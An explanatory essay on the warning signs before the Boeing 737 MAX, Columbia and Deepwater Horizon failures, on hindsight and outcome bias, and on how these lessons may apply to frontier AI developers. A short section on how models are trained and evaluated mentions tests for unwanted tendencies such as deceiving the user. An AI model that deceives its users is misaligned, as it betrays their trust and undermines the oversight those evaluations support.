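# Warning signs before the Boeing 737 MAX, Columbia and Deepwater Horizon failures, and their counterparts at AI developers

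## The three failures and how they were investigated

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the blowout on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010 killed 364 people. Official investigators spent months or years on each failure. They examined the organisations that had designed, approved and operated the equipment as well as the part that broke, and found that much of what went wrong had been visible beforehand. It is a newer question whether the same holds for frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Any comparison has to start from what physically happened in the three cases and how reliable the investigators are.

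### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner first certified in 1967. In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its competing A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft and decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737. The old engines already hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher.

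This changed how the aircraft handled, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explained in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). At a high angle of attack, meaning a wide angle between the wing and the oncoming air, engine thrust pitched the already high nose higher and brought the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a test manoeuvre that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires for certification, pilots also noticed that the control column's resistance slackened as they pulled it back, although the rules require a smooth transition. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

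MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor, a vane on the fuselage that measures the angle between the wing and the air. When the reading was high enough and certain other conditions held, the software moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Every 737 MAX has two AOA sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, and an alert meant to tell crews when the two disagreed did not work on many of the aircraft. The original design let MCAS act only at higher speeds and move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also activate repeatedly. Boeing had built an earlier MCAS with tighter limits for the KC-46,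 a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick.

The first accident began with a repair on October 28, 2018, when a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished AOA sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the jump seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two cutout switches, which removed electrical power from the stabilizer control. They landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings from the flight but not that the crew had used the switches.

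A different crew took off in the same aircraft the following day, as Lion Air flight 610. The sensor misread the angle again, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A diver also died during the recovery work. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019. That aircraft had no known technical problems before it left Addis Ababa, but after a normal take-off its left AOA sensor began giving false readings and MCAS activated four times. It crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the number killed on the two aircraft to 346. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, the last civil aviation authority to do so.

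Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigators reconstructed the flights. The House committee drew on their work to ask how Boeing came to design MCAS as it did and how the FAA came to approve it. Its inquiry began within days of the second crash and took 18 months. The committee held five hearings, sent 23 oversight letters and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. It also conducted two dozen official interviews, including those with two former heads of the 737 MAX programme and the FAA's senior official for aviation safety. Whistleblowers approached the committee with further information.

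The committee's majority staff, then Democratic, wrote the report, so it needs to be read with some care. Its findings were not bipartisan, and the staff assigned blame freely. But readers can weigh the internal emails and meeting notes the staff quoted without accepting their interpretation. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed FAA regulations. Boeing's counsel also wrote to the committee in September 2020 that employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, by name and as a new system. The staff accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS but objected to how Boeing had presented it. They also argued that if an aircraft could meet the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault.

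The airlines' share of responsibility is also disputed. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and Indonesian investigators rejected photographs its mechanic offered as proof of the sensor repair because they showed another aircraft. The committee staff replied that both pilots of flight 610 had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. Poor maintenance may well have put a bad sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, but it does not explain why one bad sensor was enough to bring down an airliner.

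### Columbia

The space shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter, which carried the crew, and the rockets and fuel tank needed to lift it. At launch the orbiter was attached to a large external tank of extremely cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen. Foam on the outside of the tank kept these propellants cold and stopped ice from forming. Near the top, where two struts joined the tank to the front of the orbiter, technicians built the foam up into wedges called bipod ramps.

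Heat was the main danger during re-entry. A returning orbiter compresses the air in front of it, making the air hot enough to melt aluminium, which made up most of the shuttle's frame. An outer layer, the Thermal Protection System, kept the heat away from the metal. Tiles and blankets covered most of the surface. The nose and the front edges of the wings became hottest, so engineers covered them with curved panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a material made of carbon fibres set in carbon. The panels could withstand the temperature of re-entry, but the space behind them was hollow, so a hole in a wing panel would let hot gas into the wing.

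Columbia lifted off in January 2003 with seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the physical cause of its loss in its *Executive Summary* (2003). At 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of foam separated from the external tank's left bipod ramp and hit the front edge of the left wing, near the lower half of panel 8. Foam had come off the tank on earlier flights, and the mission went ahead as planned. The damage did no harm in orbit, where there is no air to heat. When the orbiter re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, superheated air came through the breach and gradually melted the aluminium structure inside. The weakened wing failed under growing aerodynamic forces, the crew lost control and the orbiter broke up. The board found that nobody could have survived the break-up. Two people searching for debris later died in a helicopter accident.

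NASA itself convened the board, which had 13 members and a staff of more than 120. Some 400 NASA engineers supported the investigation, which lasted nearly seven months, and more than 25,000 searchers looked for wreckage across the western United States. Investigators examined over 30,000 documents, held more than 200 formal interviews, heard dozens of expert witnesses and reviewed some 3,000 submissions from the public. The board relied heavily on the agency it was investigating, but its report was still not gentle. Its criticism of NASA carries more weight because the investigators had worked so closely with the agency's engineers.

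The board decided early on to look beyond the foam. It explained in the second part of its main report, *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), that many investigations find a technical fault, connect it to one person's mistake, and stop. People then repair the part, replace or retrain the person, and believe the problem is solved. The board therefore examined NASA's budgets, management and history, including the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and concluded that the agency's organisational culture had "as much to do with this accident as the foam".

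That conclusion rests on a different kind of evidence from the account of the wing. Investigators can test a physical explanation against wreckage and flight data, but their claim that budget cuts or habits of communication contributed to an accident is a historical judgement. A careful reader could accept the physical explanation and still doubt parts of the historical one.

### Deepwater Horizon

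Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig. In April 2010 it was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo, about 40 miles off the Louisiana coast. The oil company BP held the lease, designed the well and kept two representatives on board to direct the work. The drilling company Transocean owned the rig and supplied its crew, and the contractor Halliburton was responsible for the cement.

Oil and gas deep underground are under great pressure and will rise through any opening a drill makes. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes how drillers hold them back. While drilling, the crew fills the well with a dense fluid called mud, whose weight presses down against the oil and gas. Mud that is too light lets them enter the well, which drillers call a kick, while mud that is too heavy cracks the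 rock and leaks away. At Macondo, the range of safe mud weights had nearly disappeared. On April 9 the mud fractured the rock 18,193 feet below sea level, and BP ended the well at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200.

The more lasting barrier is cement. Crews line a well with steel tubes called casing, then pump cement down the inside and out the bottom, so that it rises between the steel and the rock. Once it sets, it should keep oil and gas from rising. The cement lies miles below the rig, so the crew can't see whether it has sealed the well and has to infer its condition from pressures and volumes.

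If mud and cement both fail, the remaining barrier is the blowout preventer. At Macondo, this was a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed, through which all the drilling equipment passed. Some of its parts close around the drill pipe. Another, the blind shear ram, cuts through the pipe and then seals the well. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, compares the ram to a huge pair of scissors, with two blades that slice the pipe as they pass each other.

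Halliburton finished pumping the final cement at 12:40 a.m. on April 20. The crew then prepared to leave the well, which a smaller rig would later bring into production. They had to replace much of the heavy mud with seawater, which would lower the pressure at the bottom by about 2,350 pounds per square inch. The remaining fluid would then be too light to hold back the oil and gas, so the well would depend on the cement to keep them out. To check the cement, the crew ran a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well and watching for anything coming in. They misread the result, and at 8 p.m. BP's representatives, in consultation with the crew, declared the test a success.

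Two minutes later the crew began to pump out the mud. At about 9:01 p.m. the pressure in the drill pipe started to rise, although the pumps were running at a constant rate. Oil and gas pushing up from below could explain the rise. Gas expands as it rises, and at Macondo a barrel of it could grow more than a hundredfold between the seabed and the rig, so the flow kept accelerating. Sometime between 9:40 and 9:43 mud burst onto the rig floor. The crew started to close the blowout preventer and routed the flow into a device for separating gas from mud, but the flow quickly overwhelmed the device. By then gas was already above the preventer, and the first explosion came at about 9:49.

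Crew members on the bridge tried to activate the emergency disconnect, which should have cut the pipe, sealed the well and released the rig. The panel lit up, but the rig stayed attached. The fire burned until Deepwater Horizon sank on the morning of April 22. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* lists 11 dead, 16 injured and 115 safely evacuated. Oil and gas flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

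Investigators took longer to work out why the blind shear ram did not seal the well. The Norwegian company Det Norske Veritas examined the preventer after its recovery from the sea floor and found that buckled drill pipe trapped between the ram blocks had kept them from closing fully, as Claims Journal (2011) reported. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later proposed a different mechanism for the buckling. According to its announcement *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed*, the crew had briefly sealed the well by closing other rams around the pipe. This created a large difference between the pressures inside and outside the pipe, which bent it out of the shear ram's reach.

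Earlier inquiries had assumed that the pipe buckled days after the blowout, but the Chemical Safety Board concluded that it buckled within minutes. According to ENR's *CSB on Deepwater Horizon Pipe Buckling Caused Blowout Preventer Failure*, the board also concluded that the ram probably operated on the first night, and that it made matters worse by puncturing the pipe. In both accounts, the pipe lay where the blades could not cut it cleanly.

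Several bodies with different powers investigated the blowout, at times when different evidence was available. President Obama established the national commission on May 22, 2010, to find the root causes and recommend ways of preventing another spill, as ABC13 reported in *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*. The commission delivered its final report in January 2011, and its chief counsel published a fuller account of the blowout the next month, according to the law firm Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* (2011). The commission could not subpoena witnesses. It also finished before the forensic work on the blowout preventer and declined to speculate about why the device had failed. Transocean's full record of the well data sank with the rig, so the commission had to rely on a smaller set that a Halliburton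 subsidiary had transmitted to shore. It nevertheless concluded that better management by BP, Halliburton and Transocean would almost certainly have prevented the blowout.

The Coast Guard and the offshore regulator ran a joint inquiry from April 27, 2010, with the combined legal powers of both agencies. They held public hearings and coordinated forensic tests. The Coast Guard covered the explosions, fire, evacuation and sinking, and the regulator covered the well. In September 2011 the joint team named the failure of the cement barrier in the production casing as a central cause, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report cites decisions, multiple causes for Macondo well blowout, oil spill* (2011). One weakness of this arrangement was that the regulator was partly examining the work of its predecessor, the Minerals Management Service, which had overseen the drilling of Macondo.

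The Chemical Safety Board had no such history with the well. It published its technical volume on the blowout preventer, *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), four years after the accident. It counted 17 injured, one more than the Coast Guard had, and reported two cases of miswiring and two failed backup batteries in the preventer's controls. By then the board had a full set of test data that other investigators had lacked, as Oil & Gas Journal noted in *CSB reports unrecognized pipe buckling added to Macondo oil spill*, so its account of the preventer deserves more weight than the earlier ones. The Interior Secretary requested the National Academies inquiry. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council convened 15 experts for it, in fields from petroleum engineering to organisational behaviour, and their report was peer reviewed.

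### How a frontier AI model is made

A frontier AI developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure changes these numbers little by little until the network is good at predicting an enormous body of text and other data, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Further training then rewards answers that human raters prefer, or successful attempts at tasks that a computer can check. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, as programmers wrote MCAS, so the developer finds out what it has made largely by testing. Some structured tests, called evaluations, measure skills such as finding weaknesses in computer systems, and others look for unwanted tendencies such as deceiving the user. In many evaluations the model works as an agent, with tools and the ability to take a long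 series of actions without a person approving each one. The company compares the results with limits set in its own safety policy, adds safeguards such as filters for dangerous requests, and often publishes its findings in a system card. In the United States no agency has to certify a model before release, as the FAA certifies an aircraft, so the company's managers normally decide whether to release it. They often let their own staff use the model first, then selected customers, then the public. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company can watch how people use it and can change or withdraw it later. Once the company has published the model's numbers for anyone to download, it cannot take them back.

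## What makes something a warning sign, and how hindsight misleads

A warning sign is evidence that was recorded before a failure, was available to someone who could act on it, and should have raised the estimated chance of that failure. Accident reports often do not distinguish warning signs from causes, precursor events and noise.

A warning sign gives people reason to suspect a problem, whether or not it helps cause a failure. When engineers say in a staff survey that they are afraid to report problems, the survey does no damage to an aircraft, but a director can learn from it that problems are going unreported. A cause can also be present without any warning sign. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft helped cause the crash of flight 610, but nobody had reason to suspect it until it gave its first false reading.

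A precursor event is a smaller or interrupted version of the failure, such as the Lion Air flight that landed safely in Jakarta the day before the crash. A precursor becomes a warning sign only if someone records it and the record reaches a person who can use it. The captain's entry after that flight left out the most useful fact, that the crew had used the cutout switches.

Noise is evidence that turns up about as often when no failure is coming as when one is. NASA's engineers expected many anomalies on every shuttle mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that one more anomaly therefore did not by itself point to a catastrophe.

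The difficult part of the definition is "should have", because whoever judges what evidence should have meant to an engineer in 2002 or 2016 already knows what happened next.

### Incubation, noise and normalization

The British sociologist Barry Turner was among the first to study what happens in organisations before a disaster. He compared the public inquiries into three major disasters in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) and found that the organisations had several features in common. They held rigid beliefs, and other problems distracted them from the real danger. They neglected complaints from outsiders, failed to comply with regulations and played down the danger as it emerged. These features accumulated unnoticed until some event set off the disaster.

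Turner called this build-up incubation and developed the idea in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), drawing on inquiries into British accidents over 11 years. In his sequence, an organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match, then events that contradict those beliefs pile up unnoticed during the incubation period (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023, *Barry Turner*). Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, put the failure to notice down to blind spots in what people know, denial of risk, and structures that impede information.

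Turner's idea gives investigators a reason to look back years rather than hours. But an event that nobody noticed or recorded could not have warned anyone, even if it contributed to the disaster.

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied a well-documented case, Japan's surprise attack on the United States in December 1941. American codebreakers had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages, but she concluded that the signals of an attack had arrived among a mass of others that were irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote, in a passage that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff quoted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Beforehand, the same signal has several possible meanings. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff later credited her with showing how hindsight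 had led people to blame the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals buried in noise.

People can overlook a signal because of noise, but they can also see one, study it carefully and come to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), where she introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a departure from requirements because nothing bad has followed from it yet.

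Her case was the shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The design did not allow for hot gas eroding them, so the first erosion violated the specification. Engineers analysed the damage and decided that the joint could tolerate it, and NASA kept flying and treated erosion as expected from then on.

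In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, hot gas eroded the primary O-ring of one joint and reached the secondary ring behind it. The joint had nearly failed. Engineers saw that they needed data on how cold affected erosion, but the work remained a low priority because the secondary ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return. The cold returned on the eve of the Challenger launch, and the worried engineers had no test data to support them.

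Vaughan found that NASA's managers had largely followed their own procedures, but that the definition of an acceptable risk had shifted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adopted much of this account and applied it to foam strikes. It added that NASA had received mixed signals, since a flight with erosion was often followed by several without any. Vaughan worked with the board, so its agreement is not independent support for her theory.

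The safe flights in between were weaker evidence of safety than NASA took them to be. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated Challenger, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 while engineers put it at 1 in 100, according to *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website by a former spacecraft test engineer. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster without losing a crew. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were, so the record favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 67.

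The essay draws a parallel with general-purpose AI models, which also often behave in ways their developers did not expect. But the O-rings had a specification, and erosion clearly deviated from it. If a developer has never stated what a model must not do, its staff can get used to surprising behaviour without violating any requirement.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Fischhoff's paper quoted Wohlstetter and tested her observation. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He listed four ways the event might have ended and asked the students to estimate the probability of each. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as true. For three of those four groups, the sentence was false.

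Students who weren't told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those told that the British had won gave them 57%. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with different classes, using four events, which produced 24 comparisons. In all of them, students rated an outcome as more likely when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it.

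The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the Gurkha passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. One class, not knowing the ending, rated its relevance 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, higher than any of the other 11 facts, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. This result may matter more to accident investigators than the change in probabilities. The House committee's staff already knew that two aircraft had crashed when they chose what to quote from the 737 MAX records.

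Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students how each event had supposedly ended and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than did students who had never seen it. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. Investigators do much the same thing when they ask what a manager could have been expected to see.

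Later studies have mostly found the same bias, though it is usually modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. These results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to roughly 0.35 standard deviations. The 2004 paper also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, which is mildly reassuring about accident reports.

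Attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful replication by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they combined all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its description is so similar to the Brazilian study that the two may be the same. The size of the bias in any one setting is therefore uncertain, though its existence is less in doubt because many other studies have found it.

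Trying to avoid hindsight bias does not seem to remove it. Guilbault and colleagues reviewed attempts to reduce the bias and found that they did not make it smaller. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about it has no discernible effect. Helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better. For an accident, that means going back to dated documents from that period, including those that gave reassurance.

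Hindsight bias distorts how likely a failure seems to have been, while outcome bias distorts how good a decision seems to have been and can arise even when everyone knows the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On average, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher after a success.

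Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. One likely reason is that each participant saw only one version of a case. Baron and Hershey's students saw both, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The bias appeared even among participants in the 2023 study who said that outcomes should not count.

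However, Baron and Hershey accepted that an observer who knows nothing else may reasonably take a bad outcome as some evidence of a bad decision, and they gave space shuttle accidents as their example. The more an investigator knows about the information the decision-makers had, the less the outcome adds. In the three failures here, surviving emails, test results and minutes show much of that information.

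### The programmes nobody investigates

Even an investigator free of both biases would have a skewed set of cases because, as Baron and Hershey remarked in passing, people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. Turner also started from disasters. He found neglected complaints and broken regulations, but his method could not show how many organisations have the same faults and never suffer a disaster.

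Two figures are missing from most accident reports. One is the base rate, meaning how often failures occur, or a signal appears, across all comparable programmes. The other is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a signal appears before failures than in programmes that succeed. Bayes' rule combines the likelihood ratio with the base rate of failure to give the chance of failure once the signal has appeared:

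P(failure | signal) = P(signal | failure) × P(failure) ÷ [P(signal | failure) × P(failure) + P(signal | success) × P(success)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of programmes fail, so that out of 10,000, 100 fail and 9,900 succeed. Suppose also that there are two signals, one that is common in all programmes, as schedule pressure might be, and one that is rare in programmes that succeed.

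| | Common signal | Rare signal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that show it | 90% | 50% |
| Share of successes that show it | 60% | 2% |
| Failing programmes with the signal | 90 | 50 |
| Successful programmes with the signal | 5,940 | 198 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 25 |
| Chance of failure, given the signal | 90 in 6,030, about 1.5% | 50 in 248, about 20% |

The rare signal multiplies the chance of failure by 20, while the common one raises it only from 1% to 1.5%. Someone who studied only the 100 failures would probably still put the common signal first in the report, because it appears in nearly all of them and the rare one in only half.

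Even then, four out of five programmes with the rare signal succeed. A manager who ignored the signal would usually see the programme succeed and might well feel safer ignoring it next time, which is how normalization of deviance begins. Whether to stop also depends on how bad a failure would be. A 1.5% risk of crashing is far too high for an aircraft, even though a 20% risk of a late product is ordinary.

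The example also helps show how much hindsight can distort judgment. Fischhoff's students gave an outcome about twice the odds once they believed it had happened, while the common signal multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The comparison is rough, but a reader who already knows about a crash could easily mistake the effect of that knowledge for evidence from a weak signal.

Several weak signals can add up, but only if they are independent. Five unrelated signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 1% chance of failure to about 7%. But signals in real organisations tend to cluster. A project that is behind schedule is more likely to skip tests, and its staff may be more reluctant to report problems. Counting each of these as separate evidence would exaggerate the danger.

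### The case against warning signs

Some safety researchers doubt that investigators can find many warnings. Sidney Dekker has argued, notably in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, that investigators pick fragments from a long record and arrange them into a sequence that nobody could see at the time. He wants investigators to ask why the people involved thought their actions made sense. His *Drift into Failure* (2011) describes organisations that move towards an accident in small steps, under pressure from competition and scarce resources. Each step differs little from the one before and looks like ordinary work. A related article, *Drifting into failure* (2014), examines the theory that risk grows gradually, and mostly unrecognised, before an accident. If the theory is right, people inside the organisation may have nothing unusual to report.

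The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion by studying the technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody anticipated, and so tightly connected that a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. He considered accidents inevitable in such systems. No single signal points to a combination of faults that nobody has imagined, and extra safety devices can make the system more complex.

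Feynman had compared flying the shuttle with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board conceded that this comparison was possible only in hindsight, since a person playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill. NASA's managers did not see their decisions that way, and each decision seemed correct on its own.

Perrow's theory fits Macondo better than it fits the 737 MAX. At Macondo, less than 50 minutes passed between the first unexplained rise in pressure and the first explosion, so the crew had little time to work out what was happening. On the 737 MAX, MCAS relied on a single sensor, which is the kind of weakness engineers routinely look for. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on the theory but did not find it entirely appropriate for understanding the loss of the shuttle.

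Dekker's objection is harder to answer. The best reply comes from reviews that outsiders wrote before Columbia was lost, because hindsight cannot have influenced them. In 1990 the U.S. General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NASA lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. The safety offices at NASA's field centres received most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The auditors proposed centralising this funding, but NASA did not do so. Another review reported related concerns in 1999, and in 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission.

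Still, a dated document proves that somebody saw a problem, but not that organisations with the same problem fail more often. None of these three reviews predicted that foam would break a wing panel, and NASA flew the shuttle for about 12 years after the 1990 report without losing a crew. In November 1996 an outside review by NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel concluded that transferring shuttle work to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks. An investigator who quotes the critical reviews and leaves that one out is doing what Dekker describes.

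### Three tests for a warning sign

These difficulties suggest three questions to ask of any supposed warning. Did someone record it before the failure? Did it reach a person able to act on it? Was it rarer in programmes that went well?

Asking for a record made beforehand guards against hindsight bias. A dated email, test result or audit is better evidence than an interview after the accident, because Fischhoff found in a further study that people misremember even their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various outcomes. When asked later to recall their estimates, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had occurred. Dated records don't remove the bias entirely, because an investigator still chooses which ones to quote.

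Whether a fact known somewhere in the organisation counts as a warning depends on whom it reached. A concern that an engineer shared only with a colleague may reveal much about the workplace, but it gave the programme's managers nothing to act on. When the organisation itself keeps concerns from reaching managers, that obstruction may be the more useful warning, provided that someone in charge could have known about it.

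Programmes that went well are the hardest to ask about, because hardly anyone has collected data on them. Investigators can sometimes use related cases as a substitute. Earlier shuttle flights show how often foam came off without disaster. Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with tighter limits for its tanker. Other wells can show whether a shortcut at Macondo was common in the industry. None of these comparisons gives a precise likelihood ratio, but they can show whether a supposedly damning practice was normal.

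The comparison is harder still for frontier AI developers, because there are only a few of them, they keep much of the relevant evidence to themselves, and they have no long record of failed and successful programmes to compare. A signal has a close counterpart at these companies if the same kind of evidence exists there, a partial one if the evidence is weaker or less visible, and none if there is no such evidence. Even a close counterpart does not show how strongly the signal predicts harm.

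## Structural changes years before the failures

The earliest warning signs investigators found were changes in ownership, funding and supervision. Most took effect years before anyone designed MCAS or drilled at Macondo, and they were public at the time. There is little doubt that these changes happened, but it is much harder to tell whether they made the later failures easier to predict.

### Boeing's merger and the delegation of certification

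In August 1997 Boeing merged with a rival aircraft maker, McDonnell Douglas, whose chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, became Boeing's president and chief operating officer. In 2001 the company moved its headquarters from Seattle, close to its main airliner factories, to Chicago. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure linked these events to a shift in priorities from engineering to profit. Its best evidence is a 2004 Chicago Tribune interview in which Stonecipher said he had meant to change Boeing's culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

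Most of the other evidence dates from after the crashes. Once the committee's inquiry had begun, current and former employees told it that costs and production schedules had gradually displaced technical and safety considerations. The economist William Lazonick calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019. In May 2019 he argued that such payouts might have left too little for testing and safety analysis. Boeing had money to spend, since the buybacks alone came to more than four times what an all-new aircraft would have cost. An industry analyst had put that cost at about $10 billion in 2011, against $3 billion for new engines on the 737. But nothing shows that Boeing would have spent the money on testing if it had paid shareholders less, and competition with Airbus had also left it short of time.

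The committee had firmer evidence about reporting lines. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer of the 737 MAX, signed off on key design decisions but supervised no engineers. He told the committee's staff that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". He approved the more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016 without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

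The FAA had also changed how it delegated certification work to Boeing. It has never had enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checks on its behalf. It once appointed and supervised these employees individually. From 2009, under Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing selected and managed them itself. These Authorized Representatives (ARs) were therefore checking Boeing's work for the government while Boeing decided their pay and promotion. The FAA also delegated more of the work as the 737 MAX programme went on. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

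The committee found that at least four authorized representatives (ARs), Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, knew of an alarming simulator result involving MCAS and never reported it to the FAA. Boeing replied that no rule had required it to share the documents. Delegation can do harm when the regulator does not learn what its own representatives know. ARs had also reported being under pressure in a 2016 survey.

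However, delegation did not distinguish the 737 MAX from Boeing's 787, which was certified under much the same arrangements. Battery failures grounded the 787 for about three months in 2013, but it had carried passengers for seven years without a fatal crash by the time Lion Air flight 610 crashed.

### NASA's cuts and the 1996 contract

NASA's changes are easier to measure. The agency lost its main political purpose when the Cold War ended, but kept most of its programmes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's budget lost 13% of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, while the shuttle's lost about 40% over roughly the same period. The shuttle's budget lost more partly because, from 1994, the White House made NASA pay for cost overruns on the International Space Station out of its human space flight budget, and the shuttle was the only other large programme in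 that budget. In fiscal year 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

NASA made most of the savings by cutting staff.

| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA employees at headquarters (included above) | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

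NASA had some grounds for thinking the cuts were safe. In 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration reviewed the first round and found that the cuts had come mainly from greater efficiency. A NASA review in 1994 and 1995 concluded that the agency could cut another 5,900 people, just under 13% of the workforce, without compromising safety.

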